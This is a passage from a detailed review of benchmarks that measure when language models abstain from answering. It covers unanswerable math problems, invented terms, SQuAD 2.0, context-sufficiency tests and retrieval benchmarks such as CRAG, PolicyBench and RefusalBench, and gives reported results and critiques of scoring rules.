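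The Meta researchers suspect the cause is training that rewards a model only for correct final answers. Their evidence for this is weak. They tested Tülu 3, an open series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers lowered average recall from 0.53 to 0.51 in the small model and from 0.67 to 0.66 in the large one. These losses are far smaller than those in the two pairs above.

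Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that the reward matters in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with a full reward for a correct answer, a partial reward for "I don't know" and no reward for a wrong answer. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. A model can therefore learn to reason and to abstain in the same training. However, the AIME problems all have answers, so this result concerns recognizing problems that are too hard, which is a different skill from recognizing a faulty question.

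### Mathematics problems with something missing

AbstentionBench records whether a model abstained, but not whether it had a good reason. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored abstention and the reason for it separately, using two sets of mathematics problems. SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math) contains competition problems that its developers made unanswerable in five ways: deleting a key fact, making one ambiguous, adding an unrealistic condition, introducing unrelated objects or deleting the question itself. UMWP (Unanswerable Math Word Problems), which is also one of AbstentionBench's datasets, contains easier problems like those in school textbooks.

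The instructions told models to assume nothing beyond the text and, if a problem was unsolvable, to reply "I don't know" and explain why. For each spoiled problem, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of the fault to serve as the reference. The results below cover 284 unanswerable problems from SUM and 300 from UMWP:

| Model | SUM: abstained | SUM: right reason | UMWP: abstained | UMWP: right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
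| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 14.4% | 30.7% | 26.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 19.4% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 33.5% | 49.7% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 41.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 48.2% | 82.3% | 76.7% |

All the percentages are shares of the unanswerable problems. If the models gave the right reasons only when they abstained, as the instructions required, then between 85% and 93% of the abstentions came with the right reason. Most of these models thus rarely said "I don't know" at random, and their main weakness was saying it too seldom. The remaining cases matter because a user who relies on an explanation that blames the wrong part of a problem may change something that was correct.

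Liu and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 tokens per reply. Within that limit, R1-Distill-Llama-8B failed to reach a conclusion on 55% of the SUM problems, and it invented a solution on 28%. Many of the unfinished replies returned repeatedly to the missing condition. AbstentionBench's procedure would have cut such reasoning short and forced an answer, so the same behavior could appear there as a definite wrong answer.

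The title's claim that models "err knowingly" rests on two further experiments. In one, the researchers interrupted the reasoning of models that had failed to abstain and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the reasoning had become repetitive, the model answered "I don't know" at least once. In the other, they asked the model at these same points to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and its explanation was often correct. That request reveals that something is wrong with the problem, so a correct explanation is weak evidence that the model would have found the fault unaided.

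The other experiment avoids this difficulty by using a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the problem was answerable. By the end of the reasoning, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time for most of the models. The internal activity therefore contained information about the fault even when the reply showed no sign of it. Using the classifier to trigger a warning in the middle of the reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's abstention rate on SUM from 54% to 78% and lowered its accuracy on answerable problems by 1.5 points.

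### Questions about invented things

Jung and Gonen built PhantomBench with a program that recombines parts of real words and names. It joined pieces of "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with it. For names, it combined a common pattern such as "Battle for" with a rarer word such as "Wagner". The researchers discarded any result that appeared in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, books and academic papers. This left 36,901 terms and, by the category counts, 25,510 names of events, places and creative works.

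Absence from Dolma doesn't prove that something doesn't exist, and the collection stops in 2023. A more awkward problem is that people can work out what some of the invented terms would mean, such as "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so it is sensible to explain the phrase as a skin reaction to the drug. The benchmark still counts that answer as a hallucination, because its rules count any information about a nonexistent concept as one. Terms built from the same medical source make up 45% of the benchmark, so this could noticeably affect the overall rates.

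The researchers define the hallucination rate as the share of questions on which the model didn't abstain. Since no question has a correct answer, this is also the incorrect-answer rate. On the full test, six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters averaged 16.2% on questions about whether a term existed and 33.4% on questions about what it meant. The gap was much wider for some models. On a smaller set of about 1,000 terms, Gemma 3 12B failed to abstain on 33% of the questions about existence and 87% of those about meaning. For Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 3% and 35%. These models could often reject a term when asked directly whether it existed, but they explained it when the question assumed that it did.

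Larger models did not do reliably better here either. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate of giving an answer mostly fell as size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose again. The 14-billion-parameter model gave an answer 16% of the time when asked where an invented event or place was, compared with 43% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma, gave an answer 47% of the time on medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. BioMistral and the legal model SaulLM did worse than the general model they were built from.

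PhantomBench contains no answerable questions, so the researchers tested the models separately on real concepts. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which had the lowest hallucination rates at 7.3% and 9.1%, were also among the models that most often abstained on common concepts, so their low rates partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

Jung and Gonen propose invented concepts as a stand-in for rare real ones, because it is hard to write good test questions about the rare ones. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. Rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with rates on rare concepts and at 0.322 with rates on common ones. This supports the idea that models respond to rare and invented names in similar ways. But abstention is right for every invented term, while a rare disease has a real meaning that the model may have learned.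 The comparison did not check whether models' answers about rare concepts were correct, so PhantomBench cannot show how often a model would be wrong about them.

### Whether to decline a false premise or correct it

If someone asks when Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*, "Mark Twain wrote it" is a more useful reply than "I don't know", which implies that such a date exists and leaves the user's mistake uncorrected. *AbstentionBench* gives the same credit to both, and even to "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that". This is a sensible way to count failures, because none of these replies affirms the error. As a result, though, high recall on false premises doesn't show how often a model corrected the user.

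Always requiring a correction would have a drawback, because the correction could itself be false. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Of those 23, 11 contained something false or nonexistent.

The right response depends on what the model has learned. It should correct a premise that conflicts with something it can recall reliably. For an unfamiliar name, which may be real or invented, it should respond only that it has no information about such a thing. A benchmark could reward this distinction by grading the stated reason separately, as Liu and colleagues did for mathematics. It would also need questions with surprising but true premises, or a model could score well by disputing every premise.

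### Answerable questions beyond the model's reach

AbstentionBench sorts its questions into answerable and unanswerable. Arora and colleagues object that this has no category for questions that have an answer the model can't work out, such as very hard mathematics problems. They train a model to say "I don't know" to these questions. AbstentionBench counts each such reply as a mistake, while a wrong guess doesn't lower the abstention score.

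They raised this after running their model with the original two labels on 8,220 of the benchmark's prompts, 3,678 of which were unanswerable. They reported an F1 score that combines the precision and recall of abstentions, unlike the F1 used for SimpleQA. Their model scored 0.472 when prompted to be optimistic and 0.677 when prompted to be careful and avoid guessing. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 0.590.

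The comparison with the ordinary model is less reliable than the rise from 0.472 to 0.677. For their own model, the researchers counted only the exact words "I don't know" as abstention, so a reply that corrected a false premise would have counted as a failure. For the ordinary model, they used AbstentionBench's grader, which accepts corrections. But they also told their own model that it could say "I don't know" if it wasn't confident. These differences bias the comparison in opposite directions, and the results don't show which had more effect.

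A third label, for answerable questions that a model can't answer, could reverse the ranking of two models. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, 450 are unanswerable, 400 are answerable by both models, and 150 are answerable but too hard for either model. Each model abstains on 315 of the unanswerable questions and on 20 of the 400 it can answer. On the 150 hardest questions, the cautious model abstains 100 times and gets the other 50 wrong, while the other model guesses every time and gets all of them wrong.

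| | Wrong answers on the 150 | F1 with two labels | F1 with three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 50 | 71% | 80% |
| Guessing model | 150 | 80% | 67% |

With two labels, the cautious model's 100 sensible abstentions lower its precision, and the guessing model scores higher. The cautious model does if abstention is also the desired reply to the 150 hardest questions.

The flaw probably mattered little for the models in the original test. Their precision was close to 1, so they seldom declined answerable questions, even ones they could not solve. The flaw matters more for models that have learned to decline when they are likely to be wrong, like the one Arora and colleagues built.

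The new label, "beyond reach", would also have to be set separately for each model, by making it attempt every answerable question several times. Benchmarks of unanswerable questions avoid this difficulty because "unanswerable" can be the same mark for every model. Outsiders could not add the new label to the published results without running the models again, because the developers released overall scores without a label for each reply, according to a Stanford database's entry on *AbstentionBench*.

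## Questions whose supplied passage lacks the answer

Testing abstention in contextual question answering requires another kind of unanswerable question, one whose answer is missing from the supplied passage. Researchers who test programs' reading comprehension had to create such questions because many of their datasets included only questions whose answers were in the text.

### Writing questions for SQuAD 2.0

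The first version of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, had more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. A system could copy every answer from the paragraph. By 2018 some systems gave the exact reference answer more often than people did, but they could do this by picking the phrase most closely related to the question, without checking that the paragraph supported that answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer to make SQuAD 2.0.

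Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote the new questions. For each paragraph of an article, they wrote up to five unanswerable questions, with the existing answerable ones on screen as inspiration. Each new question had to refer to people, places or things in the paragraph, and the worker had to highlight a phrase that looked like the answer but was not.

The instructions to the workers included an example passage about decentralization, the movement of power from central to local government. The passage quotes the United Nations Development Programme, which calls decentralization "a way of life and a state of mind", so it answers the question "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" Changing the end of the question gives "What is decentralization according to the local government?" The passage mentions local government but gives no definition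 from it, so the correct response is to abstain. The quoted phrase is the decoy, and a system that only looks for a definition of decentralization will return it.

The two requirements block two shortcuts. Without them, a system could detect an irrelevant question by counting the words it shares with the paragraph. It could also abstain whenever the paragraph contained nothing of the right type, for example declining "What company was founded in 1992?" because the paragraph names no company. In an earlier dataset, 65% of the unanswerable questions had no plausible answer in the text. The decoys in SQuAD 2.0 did mislead systems, whose wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the highlighted phrase about half the time. For people's wrong answers, the figure was 46%.

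Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 of the new questions to see why the paragraphs didn't answer them. In 21, the worker replaced a name, number or date, and in 20 the worker used a word with the opposite meaning. In another 24, the paragraph didn't cover the point. Seven were actually answerable, and a system that answers one of these correctly gets no credit.

### How systems overtook people

SQuAD 2.0 reports the share of exact matches and an F1 score. Unlike the F1 scores of SimpleQA and AbstentionBench, this one measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer. On both measures, an empty answer to an unanswerable question scores 1 and any other reply scores 0. On an answerable question, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer usually scores close to 0, so a system that is sure the paragraph contains the answer loses nothing by guessing.

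The SQuAD 2.0 test set has 8,862 questions, of which 4,332 are unanswerable, so a system that always abstains gets an F1 of 48.9. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried got 66.3, and people got 89.5. On the first version of SQuAD, the same kind of system was only 5.4 points behind people. The human score comes from a majority vote among about five people per question, so an individual would probably do somewhat worse.

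The gap between systems and people closed within a year. Stanford University runs each submitted system on questions it keeps private and lists the scores on a leaderboard. The first system to beat people on both measures dates from March 2019. The best entry, from June 2021, has an F1 of 93.2, and no system had beaten it by May 2024.

These systems had an advantage over the crowdworkers, because their developers could train them on 130,319 questions of the same kind, a third of them unanswerable. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) cites evidence that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 performed poorly on questions from other domains. It also notes that unanswerable questions asked by people who wanted to know the answer remained difficult for models that had surpassed people on SQuAD 2.0. These models were small by current standards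 and trained for this one task, so their performance is weak evidence about the chatbots of 2026. The results do show that a model can beat people at detecting one kind of unanswerable question without being good at detecting them in general.

### Cues that give unanswerable questions away

Transfer may be poor because people who write unanswerable questions on purpose leave traces in the wording. For example, they may use "never" more often than people who write ordinary questions. A system trained on thousands of examples can learn these traces and abstain whenever it finds one, without understanding the passage. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) cites an analysis by Yatskar, who found that the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 often had false premises or were "entity salad", meaning they combined names from the passage in ways that make little sense. These features made the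 questions relatively easy to spot.

A direct test is to hide the passage and have a system predict from the question alone whether the passage answers it. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, found that such a system was right about 63% of the time on SQuAD 2.0, where guessing would give about 50%. The question's wording therefore carries some information about whether it is answerable, but far too little to explain F1 scores above 90, so the best systems must have used the passage as well.

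Asai and Choi found more cues in questions from real users, even though those users were not trying to write unanswerable questions. Their question-only system was right more than 70% of the time on Natural Questions, which consists of queries to a search engine, and on TyDi QA, a similar collection in several languages. The comparison with 63% is rough, because always choosing the more common label may score above 50% on these two sets. One obvious source of cues is search queries that are not questions. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) describes a sample of 100 unanswerable items from Natural Questions, of which 20 were not questions, including "all I want for christmas is you mariah carey tour". A working system will receive such queries and should handle them, but it can recognize them without reading a passage.

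Later benchmarks prevent systems from exploiting cues in a question's wording by using each question twice, once with a passage that answers it and once with a passage that doesn't. Kim, Kim and colleagues built their testbed this way. A system that sees only the question must give the same prediction both times, so it is right exactly half the time.

This design can bring back the shortcut that the SQuAD 2.0 rules were meant to block, because a question paired with a different passage may have little in common with it. Rajpurkar and colleagues mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones from three sources and compared the results. Their best system scored an F1 of 67.6 with the crowdworkers' unanswerable questions. It scored 83.0 with ordinary questions attached to other paragraphs from the same article, even though a program had picked paragraphs that shared distinctive words with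 the question. It scored 89.6 with questions in which a program had swapped names, numbers or adjectives. The similar-looking passages that Kim, Kim and colleagues chose reduce the problem, but similarity doesn't guarantee that a passage contains a plausible wrong answer, so they protect less well than having a person highlight one.

A benchmark can also rely on writers who don't know whether the text has the answer. For NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, people wrote questions after seeing only a summary of each article. They had no reason to make the unanswerable questions sound different, but only 9.5% of the questions were unanswerable, and some of those labels were wrong. A useful test of abstention built this way needs a very large number of questions.

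### An instruction to use only the context

Li, Tang and Yang (2024), in *Know the Unknown*, adapted the paired design to chatbots. They told each model to use only the supplied context and to reply "Not Provided" if it was insufficient. Their questions came from ASQA, a dataset that splits ambiguous questions into more specific ones, each with its own passage. By swapping passages between related questions, they obtained 3,320 questions with the right passage and 3,320 with a passage on the same subject that lacked the answer. For the question of who discovered and explained the photoelectric effect in 1887, the right passage credits Heinrich Hertz and Wilhelm Hallwachs with the discovery, while the other describes Einstein's 1905 explanation.

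GPT-4o answered 80.2% of the first group correctly and replied "Not Provided" to 85.6% of the second. GPT-3.5 was slightly better on the first group, at 82.1%, but declined only 51.8% of the second. Among smaller models, size made a large difference. Google's Gemma 3 declined 3% of the second group with 1 billion parameters, 39% with 4 billion and 57% with 12 billion.

Li and colleagues then tried to improve small models with two stages of training. In the first, a model judged whether a passage was sufficient for a question and replied with only "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". In the second, it practised answering 300 questions whose passages did contain the answer, under additional instructions about matters such as tense, length or format. GPT-4 wrote the practice answers and revised them until they met every instruction. The researchers added these instructions because a model that practises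 only on answerable questions never needs the rule about "Not Provided" and may learn to ignore it. The results for Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, support this explanation:

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Correct when the passage has the answer | "Not Provided" when it lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 58.3% |
| First stage only | 52.4% | 84.4% |
| First stage, then ordinary question answering | 77.0% | 20.9% |
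| Both stages | 79.7% | 93.0% |

The first stage made the model decline far more often, including when it should have answered. Ordinary practice then restored its answers but almost eliminated its abstentions. It could still notice missing information, though. When Li and colleagues asked this version to tag each passage as sufficient or insufficient, it tagged 66.7% of the insufficient passages correctly. The version with both stages did no better on the tags, at 66.0%, although it replied "Not Provided" much more often. The second stage seems to have made the model act on the instruction without making it better at judging passages.

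On questions that the passage did answer, the two stages reduced Llama 2's wrong answers from 8.5% to 1.4% but raised its "Not Provided" replies from 12.2% to 18.9%. Accuracy hardly changed, so it does not show that the model declined more questions it should have answered.

The gains depended on the model and the test. Mistral 7B improved from 63.0% to 75.3% on questions it should decline without losing accuracy on the others, but Gemma 3 12B gained 22.5 points on questions it should decline and lost 9.5 on the rest. Both the first stage of training and the test used questions from ASQA, though Li and colleagues kept the answers out of the training data. In their small check on 113 questions from RealtimeQA, a set about recent news, Llama 2's abstentions on unanswerable questions rose from 36.7% to 56.0%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 88.7% to 71.8%. Much of the improvement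 on unfamiliar material therefore came from declining more questions of both kinds.

### Deciding whether a passage is sufficient

Li and colleagues knew which passages lacked the answer because they had exchanged the passages themselves. When a search program supplies the text, nobody knows in advance whether it contains the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that applies to any question and text. A context is sufficient if its information supports a plausible answer to the question, which means an answer of the right type, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a context with a false answer can still be sufficient, and people can label a context without knowing the correct answer.

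Under this definition, a system may combine several facts from the text, but it may not assume a connection that the text doesn't support. If the question is which country Ali lives in and the text says only that he lives in Paris, the context is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille this weekend. If the question is where Bob was born, a text that says only that his mother was born in New York is insufficient.

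Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition. The model received one worked example and had to list the smaller questions that an answer would depend on, answer them from the text, and then give a verdict. Its verdicts matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking only whether the reference answer appeared in the text matched the labels on 81%. That method can accept a text that mentions the right name in an unrelated sentence, or reject one that expresses the answer in different words.

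The human labels also gave a small test of how models respond to insufficient text. The first three columns of figures cover the 52 cases in which the text was insufficient, and the last covers the 63 in which it was sufficient:

| Model | Correct, insufficient text | Abstained, insufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Wrong, sufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
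| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |

All these models date from 2024. Each reply in the first group changes a percentage by about two points, so small differences mean little. The difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is large enough to be informative, since it was wrong on only two of the 63 questions with sufficient text but on 19 of the 52 without it. If every passage in the benchmark had contained the answer, it would have looked the most reliable of the five.

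### Why some answers are correct without sufficient text

On three larger question sets, however, where Joren and colleagues used the automatic labels, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly even when the text was insufficient. The researchers believe the main reason is parametric knowledge, which is what a model learned in training. Without any text, GPT-4o could answer 48% of the questions in HotpotQA, which often require combining facts from Wikipedia.

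Many correct answers remained even after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer without the text. In some cases the model combined the text with information it had learned in training. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The text lists the film's actresses but not the role, so a model that learned about the series in training can complete the answer. In other cases the text clarified an ambiguous question. A model can also guess correctly when a question has few possible answers, such as which of two bands has more members. Some of the remaining cases are errors by the model that labeled the texts or the model that graded the answers.

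A system that abstained whenever the text was insufficient would therefore discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from both the sufficiency of the text and the language model's confidence in its answer. For the same share of questions answered, using both signals raised the share of correct answers by up to 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone. The benefit varied, and Gemma 2 27B showed none on one set of questions.

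They had less success when they trained Mistral 7B to abstain. Before training, the model declined to answer 11.8% of the questions in Musique, which require combining up to four facts. After training on 2,000 questions with their answers, it declined none. When they replaced the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where the text was insufficient, it still declined only 2.2%. Li and colleagues had better results with a similar Mistral model, perhaps because they trained it to judge the passage separately from answering. The two groups also used different questions and prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

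### Whether a correct answer from memory is a failure

Benchmarks differ on how to score a correct answer that the passage doesn't support. Joren and colleagues count it as correct. So do Kim, Choi and colleagues and Kim, Kim and colleagues, who distinguish four cases by whether the model knows the fact and whether the passage contains it, and expect an answer whenever the model knows the fact. SQuAD 2.0 and Li and colleagues count an unsupported correct answer as a failure.

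The strict rule affects many questions. One paragraph in SQuAD 2.0 mentions a 2011 finding that a variant of the bacterium *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death, and the question is who discovered the bacterium. "Alexandre Yersin" is correct but scores 0 because the paragraph doesn't include that answer. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, every question whose expected response is "Not Provided" has a real answer, which was in a passage the researchers removed.

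One argument for the strict rule is that an answer from memory may well be wrong. In the 52 human-labeled cases with insufficient text, the five models gave a total of 107 answers, of which only 31 were correct. GPT-4o was right in 12 of its 20 attempts, but Gemini 1.5 Pro in only five of 26. A grader that accepts the correct answers rewards a model for answering from memory, which misleads users more often than it helps them. On the three larger sets, though, the leading models were right much more often, so the argument is weaker when a model is likely to answer correctly from memory.

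A model that answers from memory can also wrongly attribute the answer to the passage. Li and colleagues gave Llama 2 a passage about the epilogue of the Harry Potter series, set in 2017, and asked when the books first came out. The model answered 1997, the correct year for the first book. But its explanation wrongly derived that year from the passage, and in doing so dated the last book to 1997 too, ten years too early. A grader that checks only the year would miss both errors, and a user trying to learn what the passage contains would be misled.

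The strict rule counts any answer as a failure, whether it is true or invented. Suppose two models each answer 30 of 100 questions that they should have declined, and one gets 25 right while the other gets five. Both fail 30 times under the strict rule, although the second would do far more damage in use. The lenient rule separates them because it accepts true answers, but its score mixes knowledge with the ability to notice that a passage lacks the answer. A model that had memorised Wikipedia could do well on passages from Wikipedia without reading them.

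The strict rule suits tests that limit the model to the passage, and the lenient rule suits other tests. Under either rule, a benchmark would be more informative if it counted correct but unsupported answers separately from wrong ones. It would also need a category for replies that say the passage lacks the answer and then give it, such as "The passage doesn't give the date, but the first book came out in 1997". Such a reply breaks an instruction to use only the passage, but it tells the reader which part the passage doesn't support.

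## Retrieved documents that are missing, damaged or contradictory

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) first searches a collection, such as a company's manuals or the web, for documents that seem relevant to a question. A language model then answers the question from these documents.

Either the search or the model can cause a wrong answer. The search may miss the right page or rank it too low to be included in the text the model receives. The model may misread a good page, or answer even when it receives only unhelpful pages. To test the model separately from the search, benchmark developers choose the documents in advance, so every model gets the same text and the developers know what it contains. They can then make the text inadequate by removing or altering the evidence for an answer.

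### CRAG and the systems of 2024

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested both steps together. It has 4,409 questions about finance, sports, music, films and general subjects. Of these, 27% ask for a simple fact, and 16% ask for a simple fact with a condition, such as a stock price on a certain date. Others ask for a set of things, a comparison, a count or a calculation, or require several facts in sequence. The remaining 12% have a false premise, such as that Taylor Swift made a rap album before she turned to pop.

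To simulate search, the researchers searched for each question with Brave and saved up to 50 of the pages it returned. For questions whose answers change quickly, such as those about stock prices, they saved the pages when they asked the question, so that the pages would match the reference answers. They also built databases covering 2.6 million people, companies and other things, and added entries with confusingly similar names. They estimated that the 50 pages contained the answer to 85% of the questions, and that the first five contained the answer to about 69%. A model that receives only five pages therefore often lacks the evidence, and should abstain unless it can answer correctly from its training.

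The results for GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, show what happened as it received more material:

| Supplied to GPT-4 Turbo | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.5% | 13.5% | 53.0% |
| Five web pages | 35.9% | 28.2% | 35.9% |
| Five web pages and the databases | 41.3% | 25.1% | 33.6% |
| 50 web pages and the databases | 43.6% | 30.1% | 26.3% |

Supplying five web pages more than doubled the wrong answers and hardly increased the correct ones. Yang and colleagues blame irrelevant search results. The effect was much smaller for Llama 3 70B, whose wrong answers rose from 28.9% to 31.1%, but it had declined fewer questions without the pages.

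These figures do not show how many wrong answers came from missing evidence. For more than 30% of the questions, the saved pages contained the answer, but the researchers' simple systems cut the text to a fixed length and left the answer out. A user could not tell from a wrong answer whether the search had missed the page, the system had cut out the relevant text or the model had misread it.

The researchers also put the questions to five commercial products, which used their own search, and had people grade the replies:

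| Product | Fully correct | Correct with minor errors | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 62.6% | 11.7% | 17.9% | 7.8% |
| Gemini Advanced | 60.8% | 10.1% | 16.6% | 12.5% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 59.8% | 13.3% | 25.0% | 1.9% |
| Perplexity | 55.8% | 8.8% | 25.3% | 10.1% |
| Meta's system | 52.5% | 9.7% | 16.0% | 21.8% |

The "no answer" category includes system errors and requests for clarification, so it somewhat overstates abstention. Even with these included, ChatGPT Plus almost never declined to answer, and it was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Meta's system declined more than a fifth and had the fewest wrong answers, but also the fewest fully correct ones. CRAG's combined score, which penalizes wrong answers, was almost the same for both. The products have changed greatly since 2024, so these figures are useful only as history.

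### Removing the fact that answers the question

*Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) presents a software library that can turn any body of text into a benchmark, and that tests only the model's answering step. A language model splits the text into separate facts and writes one question and answer from each. Two filters then remove questions that are too similar, one by comparing keywords and the other by comparing meaning. Ideally, only one fact answers each remaining question.

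The library then removes the question-and-answer pair being tested and gives the model other pairs from the set. In one demonstration, the model is asked which Apollo mission was the longest, lasting 12 days, 13 hours and 51 minutes. It receives five related pairs, including one about the first Moon landing and one about the longest Space Shuttle flight, but none contains the answer. The model replies "Apollo 17", which is correct but still counts as a failure to abstain.

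This method saves people from labeling questions as unanswerable, but it relies heavily on the filters. They measure how similar two questions are, not whether one fact follows from others. Suppose a pension guide states the age at which payments start, and elsewhere gives the age at which contributions end and how many years later payments start. If the library removes only the starting age, a model can still calculate it, and the benchmark would count a well-supported answer as a failure.

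### An experiment with government policies

Foo and colleagues used the library to build PolicyBench from documents about public policy in Singapore. It has 135 questions about immigration, 112 about pensions, 55 about driving rules and 29 about health insurance. They tested only a November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The experiment varied the instructions and the supplied facts. A basic prompt told the model to cite a fact by its number, or to write "no citation" if none was relevant, but didn't forbid answers from memory. A conservative prompt told the model to rely strictly on the supplied text and to reply "I don't know" if the text had no clear answer. The model received no facts, all the remaining question-and-answer pairs, or only the five pairs most similar to the question.

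The researchers report the share of attempted answers that were acceptable. Converted to shares of all 331 questions, their results are:

| Prompt | Supplied facts | Abstained | Acceptable answer | Unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 1.8% | 23.6% | 74.6% |
| Basic | All remaining | 26.6% | 19.3% | 54.1% |
| Basic | Five most similar | 40.2% | 17.8% | 42.0% |
| Conservative | All remaining | 49.2% | 12.7% | 38.1% |
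| Conservative | Five most similar | 60.7% | 13.0% | 26.3% |

With five similar facts, the conservative prompt reduced unacceptable answers from 42% to 26%. But the model still answered 39% of the questions without evidence, and two thirds of those answers were unacceptable. Unacceptable answers include those that omit a deadline or an eligibility condition, as well as false ones, since either could mislead someone applying for a visa.

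The model abstained less often when it received all the remaining facts than when it received five. A longer text may contain more material that seems to support an answer, though the experiment didn't test this explanation. With a third prompt, which presented the facts as somebody's opinions, the model abstained 38% of the time when it received five facts, about the same as with the basic prompt.

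GPT-4o abstained more often on the subject it answered more reliably from memory. With no supplied facts, it gave acceptable answers to 51% of the driving questions but only about 21% of the pension questions. With the conservative prompt and five facts, it declined 84% of the driving questions and 51% of the pension questions.

Foo and colleagues suggest that when a model does answer a question about a complex, specialized subject, it is likely to be right. Their evidence is that 50% of the answers on health insurance were acceptable. That was four of the eight questions the model attempted with that prompt and search method, and eight questions are far too few to support the explanation.

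A larger problem is that the published results cover only questions whose supporting fact is missing, so they can't show whether a model also abstains when the fact is present. The conservative prompt may have made GPT-4o better at noticing missing evidence, or just more reluctant to answer. Running the same questions with the facts restored would help show which.

The researchers also tested whether a second system, a version of Gemini with web search but without the reference answers, could detect the unacceptable replies. It rated 59% of them as factual, but its non-factual ratings were almost always right. Some of that 59% may have contained no false statement and been unacceptable only because of what they left out.

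### Altering a question or its evidence

Removing a fact doesn't test what a model does when the supplied text contradicts itself. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, start with answerable questions and have language models alter the question, the text or both. The alterations fall into six categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question asks for "the bat's weight", and the text mentions both an animal and a baseball bat |
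| Contradiction | One sentence puts revenue at $10 million and another at $12 million |
| Missing information | The question asks who runs a company, and the text describes only its products |
| False premise | The question asks why a company's Mars division failed, and the text says it has no such division |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for the average salary, and the text gives two of 50 salaries |
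| Non-factual question | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the text gives only their dimensions |

Alterations in each category come in three strengths. A low-strength alteration adds a slight difficulty that the model being tested should resolve before answering. A medium one creates a clear reason to decline, and a high one introduces a severe defect, often a logical paradox. Each combination of category and strength has about ten recipes, 176 in all, and the model that alters a question must follow exactly one.

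One original question asks when the East India Company took control of India. The text says that the company gained a foothold there in 1611, which is the reference answer. The altered question asks only about "the company", and a new sentence in the text says that the Dutch East India Company also set up posts in India. The model should now decline to answer because the question is ambiguous. A careful reader might have declined to answer the original question too, since gaining a foothold is not the same as taking control.

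The single-document set comes from 100 search queries in Natural Questions, each with a Wikipedia passage. Muhamed and colleagues used only questions that all the leading models in their study had answered correctly, so a failure on an altered version is unlikely to mean that the original question was too hard. They produced 1,600 altered versions, of which models should decline 1,064. The multi-document set comes from 100 questions about science, health, business, law and finance, each with ten passages, of which at most five are relevant. This set has 1,506 altered versions, of which models should decline 1,056.

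Because the alteration is automatic, researchers can generate new questions for every round of testing. Muhamed and colleagues prove that this limits the error from memorized questions. Making a fixed set larger doesn't correct that error. With a fresh random sample, only sampling error remains, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The proof doesn't show that the recipes measure the right skill, and a model could still learn their patterns in training. The two published sets are fixed, so researchers get this advantage only if they generate new questions.

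### Checking that models should decline the altered questions

Four models (Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro) wrote altered versions. An altered text may still settle the question, or its defect may belong to a different category than intended, so each of the four models reviewed every version. Muhamed and colleagues kept only those that all four approved.

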